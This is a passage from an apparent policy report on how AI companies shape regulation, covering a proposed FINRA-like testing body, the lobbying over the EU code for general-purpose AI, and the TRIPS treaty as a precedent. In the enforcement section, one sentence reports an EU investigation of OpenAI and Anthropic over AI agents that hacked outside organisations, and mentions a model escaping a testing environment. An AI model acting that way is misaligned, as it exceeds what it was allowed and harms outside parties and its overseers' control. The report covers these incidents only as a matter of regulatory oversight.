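The origin of the proposed testing body looks simpler, because Demis Hassabis published the plan under his own name. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that the body decide which models count as frontier by their scores on benchmarks, or standard tests of ability. Labs would at first volunteer models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, potentially including foreign and open-weight models. Models below the frontier would be exempt. The labs would help develop the first tests, and the body would "eventually" build secret ones that nobody could train a model to pass, though Hassabis gives no date for that change.

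Three days after Hassabis published the essay on 14 July, Bloomberg reported that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan for a body reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates American financial markets. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which carries the report, says the plan would give Silicon Valley and Wall Street a larger role in setting safety standards. Hassabis had spent months briefing the administration, other lab leaders and European officials before he published, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Ideas could therefore have passed in either direction, although the dates suggest that officials copied him. Only records of those meetings would show which.

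Hassabis also told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority. His essay says only that the board should include independent experts and open-source representatives. Anyone who later compares the body's charter with the essay alone will miss the stronger promise he made in the interview.

The essay prompted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss creating such a body, according to Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on it. They had started from different positions. *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (Axios, 2026) reports that Amodei had asked for a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block a model's release. If the three settle on voluntary tests, that demand will show what Anthropic gave up. Cohere's Aidan Gomez says the dispute is over who writes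 the guardrails and "who gets to participate", The Straits Times reports.

### OpenAI's call for global standards

On 21 September OpenAI asked the United States to lead other countries in writing technical standards for frontier models. *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards* (Constantin, 2026) describes three areas the standards could cover: how much of its own research an AI company has automated, when humans must review that research, and how to classify and report incidents. The work would run through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and national industry bodies. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements". Each government would decide whether to put the standards into law. OpenAI also wanted developers of open models to be consulted and said the standards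 should not favour particular firms or countries.

This was milder than earlier proposals from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that the company urged Congress earlier that month to adopt compulsory national rules, including independent assessments. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes a plan Altman floated in July for a forum that would make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". That condition would give outsiders a strong reason to join.

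An innocent explanation for the difference is that no world legislature exists to impose compulsory rules, and governments guard their authority. A less flattering one is that compulsory reviews in many countries could delay OpenAI's launches. The published texts are consistent with both explanations.

OpenAI released the proposal just after American and Chinese officials discussed how to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. In *OpenAI proposes AI standards after U.S., China talks*, Curi (2026) expects industry recommendations to heavily inform the American approach. If CAISI or the two governments later publish a scale of incident severity, investigators can compare it with OpenAI's September text.

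### What FINRA has that a club of labs would lack

The model for Hassabis's body is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes FINRA as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Firms that deal in securities with the public generally have to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees FINRA, reviews its rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officers. On FINRA's board, governors who represent the public must outnumber those from industry, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.

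Even with that supervision, critics call FINRA lenient. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a former head of enforcement, Brad Bennett, who said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms, counted at least 13 that qualified.

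Without a public supervisor, an AI version of FINRA would lack most of what makes FINRA a regulator. A lab could leave when a rule became inconvenient. No outsider would have to approve the rules, and a challenger that failed a badly designed test would have nowhere to appeal. Hassabis's plan includes federal oversight, but OpenAI says it will build a voluntary standards effort with other labs "with or without government support", so an unsupervised version is a real possibility.

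Supervision would not remove the conflict of interest in the funding. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares this conflict to that of credit-rating agencies, which before the 2008 financial crisis took their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. It recommends that only funders outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, while the labs pay for shared testing equipment. It also recommends that evaluators have guaranteed access to models, rather than permission for one release at a time.

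Going through a public supervisor also leaves a written record. Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) reports that an American stock exchange proposed annual independent examinations and public reports on companies' AI safeguards. The SEC normally publishes an exchange's proposed rules and invites comments, so outsiders should be able to see who asked for which change. The talks between the three labs have produced no such record.

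### Should the companies hold the pen?

People who defend letting companies write commitments and standards argue that firms know things about their models that governments don't, and that a pledge binds only those who sign it.

Developers' expertise explains much of their role in writing these rules. In July 2023 governments had barely begun to hire people who could test frontier models. Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the law professor Kevin Frazier still considers existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks. But expertise matters much more for some clauses than for others. Designing a test for help with biological weapons takes a specialist, but legislators can decide without one whether the test should be compulsory, or whether developers should respect intellectual property. The White House commitments,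 the Seoul pledge and the accord are weakest on questions like these, where companies have a stake in the answer but no special knowledge.

The second argument is true when a commitment is signed but can stop being true later. The G7 took up all eight topics of the White House commitments and addressed them to every organisation developing advanced AI, though without penalties. Hassabis's tests would bind any company that wanted to deploy a frontier model in the United States, including companies that had no part in designing the tests. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, wants compulsory rules and has asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to them, along with independent audits. Whoever draws up the roadmap could also require that, before a voluntary clause becomes binding, officials publish its drafting history and let firms that never signed propose changes to the wording.

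## Case study: the drafting of the EU code for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is much better documented than the White House Accord. Its drafters published three drafts before the final text, and campaigners obtained some of the companies' lobbying papers on those drafts.

### What the code does

The AI Act states in broad terms the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, explain how to meet those duties. The safety and security chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the code as a way to help companies comply while outside bodies are still writing the technical standards.

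Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, but not a legal presumption that they comply, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) points out. Signing therefore protects a company less than following an approved European standard would.

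American companies follow the code mainly because they want European customers. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) argue that proving compliance another way takes extensive effort. More speculatively, they add that American courts may treat a company that ignored the code as negligent. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, days before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly explained how its practices match the code.

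### Who was in the room

In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, to draft the code in four working groups. About a thousand participants could comment on the drafts and attend plenaries and workshops. Drafts followed in November, December and March. The final text came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

Model developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the working groups. In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation of this arrangement, using interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that the list for these workshops included fifteen American companies, nearly half of those listed, as well as European developers such as Mistral.

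About 350 other organisations, including rights groups, publishers and smaller businesses, had no access to the provider workshops. In the larger meetings they couldn't unmute themselves, and instead submitted questions beforehand through an online platform and voted on which ones the Commission's AI Office should answer. The investigators' sources said the AI Office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops but never did. Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19, officials were saying only minor changes were possible.

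The Commission rejected the criticism. According to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that everyone had used the same channels. The second claim seems inconsistent with the separate workshops for developers. But the Commission had a legitimate reason to hold them, since developers would have to carry out the duties and knew most about their own models. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the Act hadn't even required the Commission to include civil society. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed developers.

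Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, used several anonymous sources, and published its report ten weeks before the final code. The lobbying papers are better evidence than the interviews, because anyone can compare the requests in them with the later drafts.

In one paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU. Its chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. Such threats gave companies leverage because officials wanted well-known names on the code. A civil society representative told investigators that the code would be "a joke" without those signatures, so the drafters would concede "enough to get them to sign".

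The companies still had no veto. Nemitz and Oueslati note that the Commission could give the code legal force without anyone's signature. They also say that near the end of the drafting, a few leading American firms got private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Nemitz, a former Commission director, may well know, but the article offers no documents to support this claim.

### The complaint about the consultants

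The Commission had hired two consultancies, Wavestone and Intellera, and a Brussels think tank, the Centre for European Policy Studies, to support the drafting. In May 2025 the two campaign groups complained about the consultancies' business ties to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and had won a Microsoft partner award. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. Kroet reports in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the Commission's tender had ruled out conflicting interests that might harm the work.

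Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants prepared meetings, collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments. This work is less influential than drafting, but someone who summarises hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice. Nobody has shown that the consultants slanted a summary. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that ties to technology firms don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest.

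The complaint has no known outcome. It isn't among the key inquiries described in the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*, or among the three ongoing AI inquiries listed in The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. In an earlier case, from 2023, the Commission ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because people might see the result as biased, and the Ombudsman then closed the inquiry. Ending a contract helps only while the work is unfinished, and the code was finished two months after the complaint.

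### Three duties from draft to draft

The list of risks that companies must assess became shorter. In the second draft, it included large-scale illegal discrimination. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask that assessing this risk be optional, and the third draft moved it to a list for "potential consideration". Corporate Europe Observatory infers that the two companies coordinated, though they may both have copied a trade association's text.

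The drafters also had a legal reason for the change. Under the third draft, companies had to consider such a risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. Both conditions closely follow the Act's definition of systemic risk, and much weaker models can discriminate too. The final code restored part of the duty. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also consider fundamental rights when they look for other systemic risks, but they make the first judgement about which risks count as systemic. The duty is still weaker than in the second draft, as both companies had asked.

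The copyright provisions show a closer match between what companies requested and what the drafters did. The second draft called for "copyright due diligence" on datasets that developers obtain from third parties. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would reverse the burden of proof. Another industry paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which is in the German parliament's lobby register, recommended that due diligence be subject to "reasonable efforts". The third draft asked only for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" about such datasets, and the final code dropped the separate duty to check them. "Reasonable efforts" is a common legal phrase, so its use alone is weak evidence of industry influence. But the drafters also weakened the duty that companies had objected to, in words that an industry paper had proposed.

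The companies had less success with the rules on copyright-infringing output. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the third draft replaced a ban on infringing uses with a requirement that developers make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. The final code restored most of what that draft had removed, requiring developers to use technical safeguards to prevent such output and to prohibit infringing uses in their terms.

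*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* objected to compulsory third-party risk assessments on the grounds that they could expose trade secrets and create bottlenecks. The final code still requires independent evaluators to test models with systemic risk, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. These exceptions soften the requirement but leave its core unchanged. The second also helps challengers, because a leading developer couldn't keep a rival off the market by booking every evaluator.

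A dispute about energy use may be a better test than any of these, because here the code can be compared with the law itself. The Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, while the code seems to excuse them in some cases. The industry paper had called detailed energy disclosure disproportionate. After a member of the European Parliament complained, the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry, described in its *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*. If the exemption does contradict the Act, critics won't need to argue about which draft was best for the public, because an elected legislature has already set the requirement.

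### Who signed, and what small firms were spared

About two dozen companies had signed the code by 1 August 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No Chinese developer was among these first signatories. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code's "over-reach" would throttle frontier AI in Europe.

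The final text didn't give the industry everything it wanted. The technology trade association CCIA Europe complained in *AI Act* (2025) that the code still imposed "a disproportionate burden". Meta's refusal to sign the code is stronger evidence, because the association gave up nothing by complaining publicly, while Meta gave up the easier route to compliance and still has to obey the Act.

Small developers escape most of the expensive duties because their models fall below the threshold for systemic risk. The Act also exempts open-source models below that threshold from most of its documentation duties. A business that adapts someone else's model generally counts as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For small and mid-sized firms above the threshold, the code allows simpler ways to comply and may exempt them from some reporting.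 None of these provisions helps a challenger that is too large to qualify as a small or mid-sized firm but has far less revenue than Google.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit has only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

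On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes that the office expects providers to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). So in practice, the code also shapes what the office asks of companies that rejected it. Concessions that the signatories won during the drafting may help those companies too.

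The office asked some of the most advanced developers how they protect models from theft and how much access they give outside evaluators. It also questioned more than thirty companies about copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. By October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment.

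In November the Commission was still asking both companies for details, including the number of incidents and what they had changed since. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) warned that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and urged the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. If it doesn't, companies could gain more from weak enforcement than they did from the changes to the drafts.

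### The case for the process

Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) takes a much more favourable view. It describes the drafting as transparent and inclusive, and the code as a useful guide for other governments. It also points out that most large developers complained about the code and then signed it, which suggests the EU can still get companies to accept rules they dislike.

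The comparison with the White House and Seoul pledges supports this view. In Europe, independent experts wrote the text, outsiders could read and criticise each draft, and a public authority can now demand evidence of compliance. This openness also made it possible to trace the concessions on copyright and discrimination.

Still, publishing drafts does not by itself give everyone an equal chance to change them. Chatham House itself wants the AI Office to publish a report on which meetings should be open and how officials can handle lobbying by such powerful companies. AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, praised the final code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Van der Geest and the writers' groups would probably say that it did not meet their needs.

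### Weakening, with little sign of exclusion

The six questions, applied to this record, suggest that particular clauses were weakened. Independent experts drafted the code, but two duties moved towards what companies had asked for. The strongest example is the duty to check datasets for copyright. Weakening it mainly harmed authors and publishers, who lost information they needed to enforce their rights. The change on discrimination is a weaker example, because the Act's own definition gave the drafters a reason for it.

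Even on copyright, the companies weren't the only source of pressure. The US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the code, and Virkkunen had promised in February 2025 that the code would bring no "extra burden". A Commission already set on lighter regulation might have softened the text anyway. The lobbying papers set out what the companies wanted, but we can't tell from them how much of the change the companies caused. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, this is a plausible but unproven case of weakening capture.

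The evidence for exclusion is much weaker. In the known lobbying papers, lobbyists asked for lighter duties, which would generally help challengers too, and small developers are exempt from the most expensive chapter. A mid-sized developer above the threshold faces fixed costs that Google can absorb more easily. But there is no sign that Google or any other leader asked for those costs in order to hurt its rivals, and Mistral also had a place in the provider workshops.

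Scrapping the code would be a poor response to the lobbying, because the public case for outside testing and security doesn't depend on any company's support. Later versions could restore the lost duties. But the Commission told the member of parliament who complained about energy that it can only judge the code as a whole, not amend it. If that is right, correcting even one clause means going back to the drafters, which gives the companies another chance to lobby them. Publishing the minutes of the provider workshops before then would show whether the drafters' doubts about the copyright duty were their own or came from the companies.

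## A precedent for corporate drafting: the WTO agreement on intellectual property

In the 1980s a group of American companies, together with business federations from Europe and Japan, drafted international rules on intellectual property themselves, whereas the companies that lobbied on the EU code asked for changes to other people's drafts. In 1994 governments signed a similar text, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which binds every member of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Both the companies and a negotiator who opposed them have described what happened, so the companies' influence is easier to trace than corporate influence on the EU code.

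### Why the companies wanted a trade treaty

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to make and sell an invention for a limited time. Before TRIPS, each country chose which inventions to patent and for how long, and many refused to patent medicines because they wanted to keep them cheap. *National Seminar on Patent Laws* (Dhawan, Nand and Keayla, 1988) explains that a 1970 Indian law allowed patents on a method of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself. These method patents lasted seven years instead of the usual fourteen. An Indian company could copy a foreign drug once it found another way to make it, and a large industry developed from this copying.

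American drug companies called this piracy, although it was legal where it happened. The obvious place to seek stricter rules was the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, but each country has one vote there, and developing countries had been asking it for looser rules. Watal (2025), who negotiated for India, surmises in *WTO TRIPS Agreement* that this is why rich countries moved the subject to the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor. GATT's Uruguay Round of negotiations, which began in 1986, also covered farm goods, textiles and services, so a country that disliked stricter patents might accept them in return for concessions in another area.

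The companies could also cite a US government survey that put American losses from weak protection abroad at $43–61 billion in 1986. Emmert points out in *Intellectual Property in the Uruguay Round* that the numbers came from questionnaires that companies filled in knowing that politicians would use the results. The total could have been from $24 billion to $102 billion, depending on the losses of firms that hadn't replied. The survey still helped win over opponents of putting intellectual property on the GATT agenda.

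### A draft from three business groups

The political scientist Susan Sell, in *Private Power, Public Law* (2003), traces the draft to the Intellectual Property Committee, which about a dozen American companies set up in 1986. Its members included Pfizer, Merck, IBM and General Electric. The US Trade Representative, Clayton Yeutter, had asked IBM and Pfizer for help because other rich countries showed little interest in the subject. He did so only after years of lobbying had made intellectual property a priority in Washington.

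The committee then recruited Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, and UNICE, its European counterpart. *Analysis of the Political Processes for the Formation of the TRIPs Agreement* (Nishimura, 2007) shows that both were hesitant allies. European companies cared mostly about counterfeit goods, and Keidanren joined partly to restrain the Americans. The three groups published *Basic Framework of GATT Provisions on Intellectual Property* in June 1988. Several of the positions they agreed on reappear in the treaty.

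| Subject | Business text, 1988 | TRIPS, 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines | Patents on the substance itself, not just on the method of making it | Article 27: patents on products and processes in all fields of technology |
| Software | Protection through copyright | Article 10: copyright in programs, as literary works |
| Business secrets | Protection for "proprietary information", including the data that drug makers submit to regulators | Article 39: protection for "undisclosed information", including such data, but for no fixed number of years |

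The agreement also required patents to last at least twenty years from filing, as UNCTAD's *Patents* explains, and to let their owners block imports of copies.

According to *A Long, Strange TRIPS* (Weissman, 1996), the committee claimed in its promotional material that its close relationship with officials had let it shape American proposals. Lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence, but Watal, who negotiated against the American position, calls the business text "very close" to the final treaty.

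The change in governments' positions is better evidence of the companies' influence than similar wording, because the companies based their text on rich countries' existing laws, which governments could have copied without help. In 1987 the official European proposal contained no detailed standards for patents or copyright, and neither the European nor the Japanese proposal covered trade secrets. After the business text appeared, Europe and Japan both offered detailed standards. The committee had also told Washington that its demands were too aggressive for Europe and Japan, and the United States later relaxed them. The companies had therefore settled many of the rich countries' disagreements before the governments did.

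In return for Europe's support, the European Commission wanted protection for geographical indications, such as the names of wine regions. The American companies had not set this condition, but the treaty includes the protection.

Developing countries had no comparable draft. Most of them thought at first that the talks were about counterfeit goods, according to Watal, and India began to analyse the subject seriously only in May 1989. Ten rich and ten developing countries did much of the drafting in informal meetings without records. Technical advice from outside government came almost entirely from industry. Fourteen developing countries submitted a text in May 1990, but it was too general to compete with the detailed ones. Mattli and Woods would expect capture in these conditions, because the forum was closed and hardly anyone was organised to ask for a different rule.

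### Tariffs and a package deal

American trade law let the government punish countries whose patent rules it considered too weak. In October 1988, after a petition from the drug industry's trade association, the United States imposed 100% tariffs on $39 million of Brazilian goods. Brazil called the tariffs illegal. In 1990 a new Brazilian president promised to introduce strong patent protection, and the United States lifted them. Weissman adds that Thailand and Taiwan also changed their laws, while India and Argentina largely resisted the direct pressure.

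Resisting alone did not help India much in the wider negotiation. Watal tried to form an alliance with other Commonwealth countries whose patent laws had similar British origins, but it quickly collapsed after the United States and its allies pressured Australia and others.

The Uruguay Round agreements came as a single package, so a country could not join the WTO without accepting TRIPS. Members that broke TRIPS patent rules could face tariffs on unrelated exports. According to Sell, developing countries signed because they did not fully understand what the agreement would do, they were under economic pressure, and rich countries promised to buy more of their textiles and farm goods.

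The promise on textiles was real, but rich countries carried it out slowly. They had until 2005 to remove their import quotas, and they left nearly half of the trade concerned until the final day.

Sell argues that power and resources alone do not decide outcomes, citing another campaign that Pfizer led in the same round of negotiations. That campaign sought strong rules on foreign investment, and the result disappointed the company. The intellectual property campaign had expertise in a technical subject and a small committee that could make decisions quickly.

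### What the companies failed to get

By 1990 India expected to lose the argument over patents on medicines. It concentrated on protecting compulsory licences, which governments use to let someone make a patented product without the owner's consent, usually for a fee. The United States wanted to allow these licences on very few grounds.

Watal responded by merging the draft article on compulsory licences with a separate one on governments' own use of patents, so that the same conditions applied to both. The US government often used patented inventions without permission, especially for defence, so limiting the grounds for licences would have restricted it too. Europe, Canada and Japan backed the Indian approach, isolating the United States. The resulting Article 31 sets conditions for a licence but does not limit the reasons for granting one. Reichman (2009) says that developing countries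 lost the war over drug patents but won "a great battle" over compulsory licences.

Developing countries also won more time to comply. Most had until 2000, and those that had not previously patented medicines could wait until 2005 to do so. The poorest countries got longer, and WTO members have since extended their deadlines into the 2030s. The American drug industry threatened to oppose the agreement over the ten-year delay. Weissman sees this as a sign of how much the industry had already won, because the argument was by then about when other countries would adopt strict patents, not whether they would.

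### Who gained

The economist Phillip McCalman estimated the transfers between countries due to TRIPS in *Reaping What You Sow* (2001). A company pays to patent an invention abroad only if it expects the patent to earn more than it costs, so McCalman used patenting data from 1988 to infer what protection was worth in each country. He then calculated how much more the same patents would have earned under TRIPS. The United States gained by far the most, while developing countries and Canada lost.

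The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects 2002* updated these estimates, putting the annual net gain to the United States at about $19 billion and the net losses of South Korea and China at about $15 billion and $5 billion. These figures cover patents in every industry, not just medicines. They also leave out inventions that stronger patents might encourage, and they assume countries keep the same share of the world's inventions. South Korea has since become one of the largest owners of patents.

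Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia (2006) studied fluoroquinolones, a family of antibiotics that Indian companies were selling as generic copies. They estimated that India would lose about $305 million a year if patents removed the local versions from the market. Indian producers would bear about $50 million of this in lost profits, and patients would bear most of the rest. The foreign patent owners would gain less than $20 million if price controls stayed in place.

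The measured effects were much smaller. Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal (2016) compared Indian drugs that received patents at different times after the law changed in 2005. Prices rose by 3–6% on average, and the number of companies in the market hardly changed. The two studies are consistent because the first estimated what would happen if local products disappeared, and in most cases they did not.

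India also used the freedom its negotiators had preserved. It refuses patents on minor changes to a medicine unless they make it significantly more effective. In 2012 it let a local company make a copy of a Bayer cancer drug and sell it for about 3% of the original price. A country with few patent lawyers and no drug factories would have found the same clauses much less useful.

### How hard it was to reopen the text

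TRIPS sets minimum standards, which favours whoever wrote them. Any country can adopt stricter rules by itself, but it cannot go below the minimum unless the other members agree, and the WTO normally decides by consensus.

By the late 1990s the AIDS epidemic had made the price of medicines a political issue. Thirty-nine drug companies sued the South African government over a law meant to make medicines cheaper, and dropped the case in April 2001 after an international outcry. That November, WTO members adopted the Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health. They agreed that TRIPS should not prevent them from protecting public health, and that each country could decide the grounds for granting a compulsory licence.

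African countries led the push for the declaration, supported by campaign groups that had been absent from the original negotiations. Watal, by then a WTO official helping to arrange the talks, says the declaration confirmed rights that the treaty already contained. That confirmation was still useful to governments that feared American retaliation for using those rights.

Changing the treaty itself took much longer. Article 31 required medicines made under a compulsory licence to mainly supply the domestic market, so a country with no drug factories could not easily import them. Members agreed a temporary solution in 2003 and a permanent amendment in 2005, which did not take effect until January 2017. By then countries had used the arrangement only once, to send AIDS medicines from Canada to Rwanda.

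In October 2020 India and South Africa proposed suspending much of TRIPS for Covid-19 vaccines, treatments and tests. The United States supported a waiver for vaccines in May 2021, after what The New Republic calls a seven-month stalemate. By then, only 0.3% of vaccines had gone to low-income countries. Drug companies and several European governments argued that the real shortages were of factories, ingredients and know-how, which a waiver would not supply.

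The decision members reached in June 2022 was much narrower than the proposal. It eased the rules for five years so that developing countries could more easily make and export patented vaccines without the owner's consent. It left out treatments and tests, and members later failed to agree on adding them. The decision also came after the worst of the vaccine shortage had passed.

### Was it capture, and could it happen with AI?

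*Who Owns the Knowledge Economy?*, a briefing by the British campaign group The Corner House, argues that a small group of men captured American trade policy. The evidence of action and intent is stronger than for the EU code, because the companies published their draft and boasted of their influence. Government positions also moved towards that draft.

Whether the agreement served the public interest is harder to settle. Patents help pay for research into new medicines, and someone could sincerely believe that every country should contribute. But it is difficult to defend giving poor countries the same minimum patent term as rich ones, particularly since several rich countries had copied foreign inventions while industrialising (latecomers raise a similar objection to AI rules). It seems fair to conclude that the companies deliberately obtained rules that burdened their rivals, with only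 partial public justification, so if this was capture, it was mainly exclusionary.

TRIPS depended on a ready draft, a credible trade sanction and a package deal. AI developers have parts of a draft, including the safety policies behind the Seoul commitments and OpenAI's proposals for standards. But they have not published a joint treaty text, and they disagree about how strict the rules should be. Governments that dislike the companies' proposals could also start from other texts, such as the EU code or the Council of Europe convention. Developing countries had no similar alternative in 1988.

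The United States could use its control over advanced chips as a sanction, which could hurt more than the tariffs it put on Brazil. So far it has used chip controls mainly against military and technological rivals, rather than to make other countries adopt rules that American developers wrote. The European Union can also close its market to AI models, a power it can use against the American companies.

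Unlike TRIPS, the Council of Europe convention is not part of a package deal, so a country can refuse to join it without losing its textile exports or its place in the WTO. Sam Altman's proposed forum would come closer to the TRIPS bargain, since it would offer AI to countries and companies that follow its rules. But the American government would have to want such a bargain. In 1986 Yeutter sought companies' help in getting a treaty, whereas in 2026 the president is resisting binding rules that several of the leading developers are asking for.

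## Measuring influence from lobbying records and texts

The companies behind TRIPS published the text they wanted, so anyone can compare it with the treaty. AI companies rarely publish draft rules of their own, and an investigator has to reconstruct their requests from comments, meeting logs and lobbying returns. The work has five steps:

1. Choose one rule and collect every dated draft of it.
2. Collect each party's submissions, its meetings with officials and its spending returns.
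3. Split the submissions into separate requests, and code who made each one and what it would change.
4. Compare the requests with the changes between drafts.
5. Look for a control case, which shows what the drafters would probably have done without the requests.

The rules investigators choose to study can decide what they find. They tend to pick rules that someone has already called captured, and such a sample will make capture look more common than it is. If a rule has only one public version, as the White House Accord does, investigators have no other version to compare it with.

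A whole rule is too large a unit to code, because an agency can soften one obligation in it and tighten another, and a single code for the rule would miss both changes. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) breaks American environmental rules into single obligations, such as a deadline, an exemption or a reporting duty.

### What each record shows

American law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports. A company whose own staff lobby the federal government must register once it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter, according to guidance from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes a typical report. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million in the second quarter of 2026 lobbying on subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, and its lobbyists met members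 of both chambers of Congress and White House officials.

A US lobbying return doesn't identify which officials the lobbyists met or what they asked for. An entry such as "AI safety standards" could mean stricter standards or looser ones. The law also covers only contacts with US federal officials, so the returns show little of a company's work in an ISO committee or at the OECD. The US Government Accountability Office's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) found that 22% of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who hadn't fully disclosed their earlier federal jobs, which makes it harder to trace officials who go to work for the companies they used to regulate.

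Organisations in the EU's Transparency Register declare their yearly lobbying spending in bands. *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* explains that campaign groups use the lowest figure in nearly every band when they add up the totals. Daniel Freund (2026), a German member of the European Parliament, complains that registration isn't legally compulsory and that the EU has no effective sanctions for bad data. EU institutions also publish records of many of their meetings with lobbyists, which give the date and topic but not what the lobbyists asked for. *Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of the industry, reports that large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once every working day in the first half of 2025.

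Freedom-of-information releases can show what a lobbyist asked for, in an email, a position paper or minutes. They can also fill gaps in the public record. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, had to file a freedom-of-information request to get 146 comments on AI policy that the government hadn't posted. But officials can withhold trade secrets and internal deliberations, and these laws usually don't cover private standards bodies. Some meetings also leave no record to release. In September 2021, during negotiations over the EU's Digital Markets Act, the Atlantic Council, a think tank that Apple helps to fund, invited the EU's justice commissioner to an off-the-record dinner discussion with Apple. SOMO reports that no notes exist.

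A company's internal plans normally come out only through a leak or a lawsuit. One leaked Google memo described a strategy to "reset the political narrative" around new EU laws by mobilising academics and think tanks. Such memos are valuable as evidence of intent, which Carpenter and Moss require and public returns almost never contain.

### What the spending totals measure

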